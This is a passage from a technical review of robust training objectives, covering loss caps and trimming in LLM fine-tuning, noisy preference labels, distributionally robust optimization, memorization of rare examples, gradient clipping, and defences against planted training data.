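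Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, investigated where such a limit helps and where it does harm. (They are not the team behind the tilted loss.) They compared objectives of the form

(1 − p^α)/α

which is the formula of the generalized cross-entropy, applied here to each token. The pull on the correct logit is p^α(1 − p), and it is greatest at p = α/(1 + α). Setting α = 1 gives the plain-probability objective, whose gradients are those of dynamic fine-tuning. They also tested a threshold: ordinary NLL for tokens with a probability of at least 0.2, and no gradient for the others. This has the same effect on training as capping each token's NLL at 1.61.

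| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Plain probability (α = 1) | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| α = 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| NLL with threshold 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the solution with 900 probable and 100 improbable tokens, the improbable tokens account for 92% of the total pull under NLL, 10% under plain probability, and none with the threshold.

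In their main experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on three kinds of task: 67,000 mathematics problems from NuminaMath-CoT, 23,000 medical reasoning examples, and 40,000 figfont puzzles, in which the model has to read text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. They chose the puzzles because pretraining data contain almost nothing like them. Before fine-tuning, they measured the mean probability that each model assigned to the tokens of the training answers. The table shows their results for two models per task, as average accuracy in percent (for the puzzles, the share of exactly correct answers).

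| Task | Model | Mean probability before | Untrained | NLL | Plain probability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.8 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 | – |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | – |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | – |
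| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | – |

On mathematics, both limits beat NLL for all four models tested. On medicine, the averages differ by less than two points because larger differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, plain probability was 13 points ahead on one of the ten medical benchmarks and 10 points behind on another.

On the puzzles, training with plain probability was worse than no training. A measure of how closely Qwen2.5-7B's answers resembled the correct text fell from 45 to 10, while NLL raised it to 82. The other three models hardly learned to solve the puzzles even with NLL, so most of the evidence here comes from a single model. NLL also did better in a more practical test, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on instructions in seven languages with little pretraining data, including Marathi, Yoruba and Zulu. Average accuracy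 with NLL was 16.1% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 16.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 11.5% and 13.3% with plain probability.

They also varied model size on one task, general instruction following. A judge preferred the plain-probability model's answers to the NLL model's in 41% of comparisons with 3 billion parameters, 50% with 7 billion and 57.5% with 14 billion. However, the learning rate was fifty times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, so size may not be the only cause.

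### What an improbable token is evidence of

These results are consistent with the fact that an improbable token may be either wrong or correct but new to the model. Suppose 2% of the tokens in the training answers are wrong and the model assigns low probability to all of them. If it also assigns low probability to 2% of the correct tokens, about half of the improbable tokens are wrong, and ignoring them removes every error and only 2% of the correct tokens. If it assigns low probability to 90% of the correct tokens, only about one improbable token in 45 is wrong, and ignoring them discards nearly everything the model could learn from the data. The same arithmetic applies to rare groups of examples.

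Limiting the influence of improbable tokens helps when a low probability is evidence that the token is bad, but does harm when it reflects something the model has yet to learn. The mean probability the model assigns to the training tokens before fine-tuning is a rough guide to which case applies. Li and colleagues recommend measuring it, but warn that a model can assign high probability to wrong tokens.

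Their theory also depends on wrong tokens. In a simplified setting, they compare how much each objective improves accuracy at the start of training. NLL always improves accuracy faster on correct tokens. For a strong model, they prove that plain probability does better overall only if a large enough share of tokens is wrong.

The most direct test of the account changes only the labels and keeps the task and model the same. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday facts. Both models answered over 80% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. With the original labels, Qwen2.5-14B reached 95.0% accuracy under NLL and 93.4% under plain probability. With some labels corrupted, it reached 27.0% under NLL and 91.6% under plain probability. As expected, NLL lost more accuracy, but the size of its drop is puzzling. Li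 and colleagues describe the corruption as small, yet 27.0% is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In the experiments with photographs, NLL lost far less accuracy even when half the labels were wrong.

Li and colleagues classify the model as weak on the clean version of this test and strong on the noisy version, although the model's knowledge is the same in both. Label quality seems to matter more here than the model's capability.

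#### Learning from tokens the model already knows

In a further experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues traced most of NLL's disadvantage on mathematics to the least probable 10% of tokens. Training on only the most probable 10% gave the highest accuracy. Removing errors would not easily explain this result on its own, because a model can learn little new from tokens it already predicts with near certainty.

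The way the answers were scored may explain part of the gain on mathematics and part of the contrast with the other tasks. On mathematics, the models sampled each token in proportion to its probability, so an unlucky choice could spoil an otherwise good solution. The plain-probability objective is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely token, which makes unlucky choices rarer. On the medical questions and the puzzles, the models always chose the most likely token, so the objective could not help in this way.

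### Long chains of thought

Yu, Liang and colleagues tested the account on a single subject, mathematics, in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (October 2026). They studied distillation, in which developers train a model on reasoning written by another model. They trained four models on three sets of solutions. The simple set came from NuminaMath-CoT and averaged 426 tokens per solution. Qwen3-4B wrote the other two, the medium set with its "thinking" mode off (1,337 tokens) and the complex set with it on (9,062 tokens). The complex solutions contain false starts, expressions of doubt and backtracking, and words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" are common. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, first for NLL and then for plain probability.

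| Model trained | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

On the simple set, training with plain probability gives accuracy 8.5 to 14.6 points higher than NLL, which confirms the earlier results, but on the complex set its accuracy is 5 to 29 points lower. The subject and the models are the same, so a model's strength in mathematics can't by itself determine which objective is better. For Qwen2.5-7B, switching from the simple to the medium set raised accuracy under NLL by 19 points, more than switching objectives did on the simple set, so better solutions made it unnecessary to limit the influence of improbable tokens.

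Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the role of the improbable tokens. They argue that these tokens are mostly noise in short solutions, but that many of them in long solutions are points where the reasoning changes direction, so a model that hardly learns from them loses track of the reasoning. They cite answer length as evidence. After training on the complex set with plain probability, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 29,000 tokens per answer, compared with 14,000 under NLL, as if it had not learned when to stop. But the two Qwen3 models wrote shorter answers under plain probability, and they lost accuracy too.

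The explanation is plausible and agrees with the account above, but this is not a clean test of it. The three sets differ in source as well as complexity, and training on the simple set took one pass through the data instead of three. Yu and colleagues also used the same training settings for both objectives rather than tuning them for each.

Their results support the suspicion about sampling. After training on the medium set, Qwen3-4B-Base answered slightly more accurately with plain probability (44.1%) than with NLL (42.8%). But when Yu and colleagues counted the problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, it solved 62.5% with plain probability, 69.6% with NLL, and 62.8% before any fine-tuning. Plain probability had made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but had not extended the range of problems it could solve. Qwen2.5-7B showed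 a similar gap between the objectives (61.0% with plain probability against 68.1% with NLL), but Llama did not.

They also found that solutions with wrong final answers can still be useful training examples. Models trained only on such solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones. Many of the wrong solutions contained a single mistake in otherwise sound reasoning, so discarding whole solutions because of their errors would have removed a lot of useful text.

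### Pulling back the largest preference losses

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often train a model on preferences. Each item is then a prompt with two responses, of which an annotator has preferred one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), computes a margin for each pair:

margin = β × (log(P/R) under the model − log(P/R) under the original model)

Here P is the probability of the preferred response, R is the probability of the rejected one, and β is a constant. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). If the annotator mixed up the two responses, a model that has learned the right preference has a strongly negative margin on that pair, and therefore a large loss.

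Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, limit these losses without discarding the pairs. They take the 0.7 quantile of the losses in each batch as a threshold τ, and pull every loss L above it towards τ:

limited loss = (1 − λ) × L + λ × τ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as L rises further above τ. It is also larger in batches where many margins are negative. The paper's reason for not dropping these pairs is that many are correct but difficult, and the model can still learn from them.

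The rule preserves some influence for moderately large losses but none for the most extreme ones. Because 30% of the batch lies above τ, λ equals s/0.3 times the ratio of the pair's excess over τ to the average excess, up to a maximum of 1. The strength s varies by batch between 0.02 and 0.5. If s is 0.15, a pair with an average excess has a λ of 0.5 and keeps about half its influence. A pair with at least twice the average excess has a λ of 1, so its loss becomes τ and it has no influence in that step, exactly as under a hard cap.

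CompassDPO's second mechanism starts after the first 30% of training. It selects a few pairs on which the model's preference strongly contradicts the annotator's label, and mixes each pair's loss with the loss it would have if the two responses were swapped. In effect, this partly relabels those pairs.

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety, after swapping the two responses in up to 30% of the pairs. The table shows the share of test prompts that the model answered unsafely, according to an automated judge. Dr.DPO is an earlier method that also reduces the influence of pairs with large losses.

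| Method | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO does best at every level of label flipping, and its lead over Dr.DPO grows from 4 to 10 points. Its lead over DPO is already 44 points with no labels flipped and only slightly larger with 30% flipped. Either the original labels contain many errors, or CompassDPO helps for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues tested its two mechanisms separately, both improved on DPO, and the limit on large losses contributed more.

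On Llama-3.2-3B, a version of CompassDPO that drops the pairs with the largest losses was slightly safer than CompassDPO on some measures, but it scored lower on general knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. CompassDPO itself refused more harmless requests than DPO did. Some of the pairs with large losses evidently helped the model learn when an answer was acceptable.

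## Rare legitimate cases and outliers

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a skin mark a 95% chance of being harmless, but the label is "melanoma". The loss is 3.0 whether a clerk mislabelled an ordinary mole or the photograph shows a rare kind of melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole. Trimming, capping and compressing use only the losses, so they treat both cases alike.

### How much of a small group trimming removes

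In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 items, 9,500 are common items with correct labels and small losses, 200 (2%) are common items with wrong labels, and 300 (3%) are correctly labelled items from a minority group on which the model does badly. The table shows how many of the last two kinds remain after a developer trims the items with the largest losses. If those two kinds have equal losses, the numbers are averages.

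| Trimmed share | Equal losses | Wrong labels have larger losses | Minority has larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 wrong, 300 minority | 200 wrong, 300 minority | 200 wrong, 300 minority |
| 1% | 160 wrong, 240 minority | 100 wrong, 300 minority | 200 wrong, 200 minority |
| 2% | 120 wrong, 180 minority | 0 wrong, 300 minority | 200 wrong, 100 minority |
| 3% | 80 wrong, 120 minority | 0 wrong, 200 minority | 200 wrong, 0 minority |
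| 5% | 0 wrong, 0 minority | 0 wrong, 0 minority | 0 wrong, 0 minority |

If minority items and wrong labels have equal losses, no trimmed share improves the mixture, because trimming removes three minority items for every two wrong labels until both kinds are gone. Knowing the contamination fraction doesn't solve the problem. Trimming exactly 2% removes all the wrong labels and nothing else if they have the larger losses, but if the minority items do, it removes two thirds of them and no wrong labels.

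The damage would be hard to see in the average accuracy, because a model that gets every common item right and every minority item wrong is still 97% accurate on correctly labelled data.

### Giving the largest losses more weight

Developers who worry about small groups often do the opposite of trimming and train on the worst items. The usual objective is CVaR, the mean loss over the worst share α of items, which also has this form:

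CVaR = the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of η + (mean of max(L − η, 0)) / α

The best η is the loss that a share α of the items exceeds. Items above it have a gradient weight of 1/(αn), and all others have a weight of zero.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss over the worst α share of items. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, no group's mean loss can exceed the CVaR, because no set that large can have a higher mean than the worst items. Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's mean loss, even if the developer doesn't know which groups exist.

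CVaR is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) explains that DRO often minimizes the mean loss under the worst of a set of plausible distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting of the data that multiplies each item's weight by at most 1/α. χ²-DRO instead limits the average squared change in the weights. For a group share α, the χ²-DRO objective equals the mean loss plus (1/α − 1) standard deviations of the loss, as long as every item keeps some weight.

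In the example with 10,000 items, the worst 5% are the 200 wrong labels and the 300 minority items. Under CVaR with α = 5%, the minority items' share of the total weight rises from 3% to 60%, but the wrong labels' share also rises, from 2% to 40%.

#### Minimizing the maximum loss

The most extreme option is to train only on the largest loss. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) defends this with an argument about rare examples. If a kind of item makes up less than 1% of the data, a model with an average error of 1% may fail on nearly all items of that kind. Ensuring good performance on them requires training until the model gets almost every item right.

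They also argue that a few rare examples can be enough. Suppose common photographs have already taught a face detector to look for eyes, a nose, a mouth and skin colour, but not which of these a face must have. There are 16 possible rules, one for each subset of the four features, and the correct one requires all four. Rare pictures, such as one of a watermelon with two dark spots but no nose or mouth, can expose the wrong rules. If each wrong rule fails on at least one in eight rare pictures, the chance that any of the 15 wrong rules fits 55 of them is below 1%. Fifty-five rare pictures therefore identify the correct rule with over 99% probability, even among millions of common ones, provided that the algorithm has to fit every picture. But if one of the 55 is mislabelled, the correct rule no longer fits them all, and the algorithm will reject it.

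Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's algorithm picks half of its training items at random and the other half with probabilities that grow exponentially with past losses. On photographs of faces and backgrounds, it reached a test error of 0.14% after 27 passes through the data, while ordinary training still had an error of 0.35% after 14,000 passes. This result is strong, but it applies only to clean data, because they had first removed every image that a trained network misclassified. That probably removed both the label errors and the hardest faces. They also measured only the overall error, not the error on a rare group.

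One proposal for data with outliers is to train on a random subsample small enough to contain no outliers but large enough to contain many rare items. The paper acknowledges that outliers must be fewer than rare examples, but the requirement is far stricter in the case it works out. Keeping the risk of failure to 3% requires about 4,600 rare examples per outlier, while the example with 10,000 items has 1.5 per outlier.

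### DORO: trim first, then train on the tail

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, combine trimming with DRO. At each training step, their method does the following:

1. It computes the losses of all items in the batch and sorts them.
2. It drops the largest ones, up to a share ε that the developer sets to at least the suspected contamination fraction.
3. It finds the threshold η that a share α of the remaining losses exceed.
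4. It adjusts the model to lower the losses above η.

This version is for CVaR, and the χ²-DRO version differs only in the last two steps. A dropped item can return later, as in Shen and Sanghavi's procedure.

The next table shows how the total gradient weight is distributed in the example, with ε = 2% and α = 5%.

| Objective | Wrong labels | Minority | Common, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 3% | 95% |
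| CVaR | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| DORO, equal losses | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| DORO, wrong labels have larger losses | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| DORO, minority has larger losses | 41% | 20% | 39% |

DORO works very well when outliers have larger losses than every legitimate item. When the minority's losses are larger than the outliers', it does worse than plain CVaR, because it removes most of the minority's weight without reducing the weight of the wrong labels.

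#### Two explanations of the same data

Zhai and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid this problem entirely. A simplified version of their proof compares two models. The first has a loss of 10 on 2% of items and 0 on the rest, and the second has a loss of 1 on every item. If the large losses are legitimate, the first model's CVaR at α = 10% is 0.02 × 10 / 0.1 = 2, and the second model is better because its CVaR is 1. If the large losses come from outliers, the first model is better because its true CVaR is 0. The data are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the data will choose the worse model in one of them, with a CVaR 1 higher than the better model's.

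The mean has the same ambiguity, but the 2% of items contribute only 0.2 to it. Dividing by α makes that contribution ten times as large. Concentrating on small groups therefore increases the damage from not knowing which items are outliers.

Zhai and colleagues also prove a guarantee for DORO. If σ² is an upper bound on the mean squared loss over clean data, no group's mean loss exceeds the larger of these two numbers:

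3 × (the DORO objective) and 3 × (σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε))

For a smallest group of 3% and an ε of 2%, the second number is 14.3σ. But the mean loss of a group with share α can never exceed σ/√α, which is 5.8σ here, so the guarantee adds nothing. The guarantee is tighter than this limit only if ε is less than about a ninth of the smallest group's share, or 0.33% for a group of 3%.

#### The experiments

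Zhai and colleagues first tried to show that outliers are why DRO often does poorly. They used COMPAS, a data set with 5,049 training items for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Models trained with CVaR and χ²-DRO were less accurate than one trained on the mean loss, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then trained a model on the mean loss, removed the 200 items with the largest losses, and repeated this four times, each time with a new model. On the remaining 4,049 items, both DRO methods were accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in this smaller set, training on the mean loss became only slightly less accurate, but the DRO methods became much less accurate and were unstable again.

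The flipped labels are good evidence that DRO is sensitive to wrong labels. The removals are weaker evidence that the original data contained many wrong labels, because removing accurate records of unpredictable people would stabilize DRO just as removing errors would. Even the best models get about 30% of COMPAS cases wrong, since nobody can predict well who will reoffend. The 1,000 removed items, a fifth of the data, probably include many accurate records of people who did not do what the model predicted, and some may have been hard cases from small groups. Zhai and colleagues concede that their procedure may remove some legitimate items and leave some outliers.

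They also tested DORO on two larger data sets. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognize blond hair. CivilComments contains 269,038 online comments to classify as toxic or not. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group, in percent. COMPAS has four overlapping groups, and the other data sets have 16 each.

| Objective | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
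|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons with the corresponding DRO method. The clearest gain is on CelebA, where CVaR with DORO has worst-group accuracy 18 points higher than the mean loss and average accuracy only two points lower. On COMPAS, the differences are tiny, and the groups (men, women, white people and others) are not small. On CivilComments, the 95% confidence intervals for the mean loss and for CVaR with DORO overlap.

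Ideally, ε is large enough to cover the outliers but smaller than the smallest group that matters. On CelebA, the best setting for CVaR was 0.5%, or about 814 photographs, which is fewer than the 1,387 in the smallest group, blond men. On CivilComments, the best setting was 1%, or about 2,690 comments, which is more than the 1,003 in the smallest group, toxic comments about less common religions. DORO still produced a gain there, presumably because the largest losses came from many groups, but nothing in the method would have prevented it from dropping the whole smallest group. When Zhai and colleagues varied ε on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell.

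The results also depend on group labels, even though training doesn't use them. Accuracy fluctuates during training, so Zhai and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they instead chose by average accuracy on CelebA, CVaR with DORO lost its 18-point advantage, with worst-group accuracy of 45.4% against 45.8% for the mean loss. Choosing by the lowest CVaR or DORO objective on the validation data did not restore the advantage.

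### Why rare examples may have to be memorized

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model must memorize the labels of rare and atypical items to come close to the best possible accuracy. By his definition, a training algorithm memorizes an item's label if the trained model predicts it correctly but would be unlikely to do so without that item in the training data. In his theory, the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases rather than noise in the labels. Trimming, by contrast, assumes that a model learns little of use from items it can fit only by memorizing them.

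Refusing to fit apparent outliers can raise a model's error when they are legitimate rare cases. Suppose there are 1,000 rare types of item, each with a probability of one in 100,000, together making up 1% of the population. In a training set of 100,000 items, about 368 types don't appear at all and another 368 appear exactly once. Each of those single examples looks like an outlier, since nothing else in the data resembles it. If a model can handle a type only after fitting an example of it, the missing types cause an unavoidable error of 0.37%. Refusing to fit the types that appear once raises the error to 0.74%.

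In 2020, Feldman and Zhang followed up Feldman's theory with empirical work. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, explains that such studies distinguish a training item's self-influence, which is its effect on the model's prediction for that same item, from its cross-influence, which is its effect on predictions for test items. Mislabelled items and useful rare ones both have high self-influence, so that measure can't separate them, but only the useful ones substantially help the model with at least one test item. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to models that use a memorized rare feature in new combinations with other features.

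*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, warns that memorizing wrong labels can reduce accuracy if there are many, and that it is unclear how well the theoretical results carry over to typical data sets. The calculation above also assumes that one example is enough to learn a type. If the 368 single items included many wrong labels, fitting them would help much less.

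### Clipping and small groups

Per-example clipping keeps every example, but it can still harm a small group. Suppose 97 common items each pull a parameter down by 0.1, and three minority items each pull it up by 5. The net pull is 15 − 9.7 = 5.3 upward, so training moves the parameter in the minority's favour. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 reduces the minority's total pull to 3 but leaves the common items' pull at 9.7, because their gradients are already shorter than 1. The net pull is then 6.7 downward.

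The evidence comes mostly from differentially private training, which also adds random noise to the clipped gradients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested how this training affects small groups in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). On MNIST, they kept 500 images of the handwritten digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. The accuracy of both private and ordinary models depended on the size of the small class. With 50 images of the 8, clipping and noise prevented the private model from learning the digit at any privacy budget below 10 (a smaller budget means stronger privacy). Longer training did not generally close the gap to an ordinary model.

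These experiments combine clipping with noise, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from clipping. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found that both contribute. Their remedy adjusts each group's contribution according to how much clipping distorts its gradients, so it requires group labels. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) reports that other researchers linked the unequal harm to groups with larger gradients, as in the example with 97 and three items.

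*Privacy at a Price* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion about clipping. A lower clipping threshold limits how much one person can affect the model, so the same privacy requires less noise. In the paper's experiments, with a lower threshold, a gap between groups appeared only at stronger levels of privacy. The two findings are compatible because a lower threshold distorts the gradients more but reduces the noise needed. If a developer clips only to limit outliers, a lower threshold still distorts the gradients more, but there is no added noise to reduce.

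### Recent attempts to protect both

*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) addresses a related problem, dataset pruning, which saves computing time by training on only part of the data in each pass. The method keeps a larger share of items from classes with high losses. Within each class, it favours items with large losses, choosing them in proportion to e^(L/β), where L is the item's loss and β is a constant.

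One extreme loss could dominate this selection, so RCAP caps the losses it uses to select items at the largest loss in the class before training. Hassan and colleagues reason that an item with a higher loss than an untrained model gave it may have a wrong label or a corrupted input. With β = 1, an item with a loss of 10 would be about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with a loss of 0. A cap of 2.3 reduces that factor to about 10. But a capped item still has as high a priority as any other in its class, and if chosen, it contributes its full gradient.

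The table shows the percent accuracy on the worst class after training on 10% of the data per pass. MetriQ is an earlier method that also accounts for classes but fixes its selection before training. iNaturalist is a collection of nature photographs in 13 categories of very different sizes.

| Data set | All data | RCAP | MetriQ | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 85.1 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
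| CIFAR-100 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| CelebA | 90.1 | 91.2 | 89.4 | 84.3 |
| iNaturalist | 69.7 | 68.5 | 65.1 | 0.7 |

On the two unbalanced data sets, CelebA and iNaturalist, most of the gain over random selection seems to come from considering classes at all, since MetriQ comes close to RCAP. Hassan and colleagues added no wrong labels in these experiments, so the results don't establish that the cap protects against them. A method that favours a rare class can also favour mislabelled items. If a data set has 9,700 items of a common class and 300 of a rare one, and annotators put 1% of the common items in the rare class, almost a quarter of the items labelled as rare are wrong.

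*Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea behind DORO to models that predict how long patients will survive. The standard loss for such models compares each patient who died with all those still under observation at that time. Each patient's loss therefore depends on other patients, so the algorithm can't simply sort the losses and drop the largest. It repeatedly adjusts two sets of weights, one to reduce the influence of suspected outliers and one to emphasize the fraction α of the remaining patients with the largest losses. For ordinary per-item losses, this is the same as CVaR with DORO.

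In a simulation with 3,000 training items, 90% belonged to a majority, 8% to a minority and 2% were outliers. Kim and colleagues measured the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order (guessing gives 0.5). On the worse of the two groups, a standard model reached about 0.55. The new method fluctuated widely without trimming and reached nearly 0.70 with ε = 5%. The simulation meets DORO's conditions by design, because 5% is larger than the outliers' share and smaller than the minority's. The outliers also tend to have larger losses than the minority, because both risk factors work in the opposite direction and twice as strongly for them as for the majority, while the minority differs from the majority in only one factor.

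The gains on real patients were smaller. Kim and colleagues used METABRIC, a breast cancer data set, and planted outliers by reversing the predicted risks of the 2% of training patients with the highest risk. In one setting with linear models, the C-index on the worst of four groups was 0.50 for a standard model, 0.57 for DRO and 0.61 for the new method. On FLC, a data set on survival in the general population, the scores were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, and these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. The new method also predicted survival less accurately on average on FLC, with an integrated Brier score of 0.119 compared with 0.100 for the standard model (lower is better).

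Kim and colleagues chose their settings by the loss on the validation patients on whom the model did worst, without the group labels that Zhai and colleagues used. This was easier because they planted outliers only in the training data.

### Information that separates the two kinds of item

A developer who has group labels can average losses within each group before comparing groups. Mislabelled examples, if spread evenly, raise every group's mean loss by a similar amount, so a neglected group still stands out. This is why Li, Beirami and colleagues could combine a negative tilt on single examples with a positive tilt on classes. Group labels don't help with a rare kind of item inside a group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) makes this objection to group DRO, which minimizes the mean loss of the worst labelled group but doesn't account for changes in the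 mix of items within groups.

A second annotation can settle individual cases. In the example with 10,000 items, only the 500 with large losses need checking. If a second annotator makes independent errors on 2% of them, discarding the items on which the two annotators disagree removes about 196 of the 200 wrong labels and 6 of the 300 minority items. Trimming the same number of items by loss, when the losses are equal, removes about 80 wrong labels and 120 minority items. The advantage of a second annotation shrinks if annotators find the minority items harder, and it disappears if they all make the same mistake.

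How early a network fits an item is weaker evidence of whether the item is mislabelled. Shen and Sanghavi found that networks fit clean items earlier than mislabelled ones, but a network may also be slow to fit a correct item of a rare type. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports that networks tend to memorize both atypical and noisy examples, and that similar networks learn clean examples in a fairly consistent order. Comparing several training runs might therefore reveal more than the loss in one run.

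A more direct test is to train on half the data and measure losses on the other half. If the first half contains 150 minority items, the model can learn from them, and the losses of the 150 in the other half should fall. Random wrong labels don't help predict one another, so their losses stay high. This test applies cross-influence to whole groups. For single items, *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) uses influence functions, which estimate an item's effect without retraining. Systematic errors pass the split test because they do predict one another. A correct item that is the only one of its type fails it, so someone has to check the original record or collect more examples.

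## Extreme items planted by an attacker

Past error rates poorly predict the damage an attacker can do, so a defence has to work even if the attacker chooses the most damaging items.

### What a cap guarantees

A cap protects a score in this way. If losses can't be negative and the cap is c, every capped loss lies between 0 and c. Replacing one of n items then changes the mean by at most c/n, and replacing a share ε of them changes it by at most

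ε × c

With a cap of 5, an attacker who controls 1% of the items can move the mean capped loss by at most 0.05, however large the losses on those items. The gap between two models can move twice as far, because a planted item can raise one model's loss and lower the other's. A lead is therefore safe only if it exceeds 2εc, where ε is the attacker's share of the items and c is the cap. With a cap of 1, Model A led with a mean loss of 0.28, against 0.37 for Model B. If an attacker replaces one of the nine ordinary items with one on which A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0, B leads with a mean loss of 0.34, against 0.36 for A.

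A lower cap restrains the attacker more but also removes more of the legitimate large losses. In the earlier Pareto example, where the probability of a loss above x is 1/x³, a cap lowers the mean by 1/(2c²). With a share ε of planted items, the total error is at most

1/(2c²) + εc

For ε = 0.1%, this limit is smallest at a cap of 10, where it is 0.015. It is 0.025 at a cap of 5 and 0.10 at a cap of 100.

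Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, apply the same trade-off to training. For a smooth objective and a small ε, they prove that the damage to a model's loss on clean data generally grows with ε², so halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. With heavy tails like those in the Pareto example, even if the developer picks the best cutoff for each ε, the damage grows with ε to the power of 4/3 if data are plentiful, and to the power of 3/5 if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. Halving ε then cuts the damage only to about 40% or 66%. These exponents come from a linear regression model. Halder and colleagues also found that the damage followed a non-integer power of ε in real pretraining runs, but they present the link between this finding and the model as a hypothesis.

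### Why the guarantee weakens in training

The εc bound holds for one fixed model, but training uses the altered data to choose among many. Suppose training finds the model with the lowest mean capped loss on the altered data. The planted items can lower that model's mean capped loss and raise that of the best model on the original data by at most εc each. The chosen model's mean capped loss on the original data is therefore at most 2εc above the lowest possible.

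A small rise in the mean loss can mean many mistakes. With a cap of 5 and ε = 1%, 2εc is 0.1. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer has an NLL of at least 0.69, so if a perfect model exists, a mean loss of 0.1 is compatible with up to 14% wrong answers. Training may also fail to reach the global minimum, because a capped objective is not convex. The bound covers only the kinds of input in the original data, so it does not limit how the model responds to a phrase that occurs only in planted items.

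### Trimming planted items from regression data

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues tested trimming as a defence for linear regression in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018). Their method, TRIM, works like the iterative trimmed loss minimization described earlier, except that the first fit uses a random subset of items. If there are n clean and p planted items, each round keeps the n items with the smallest errors.

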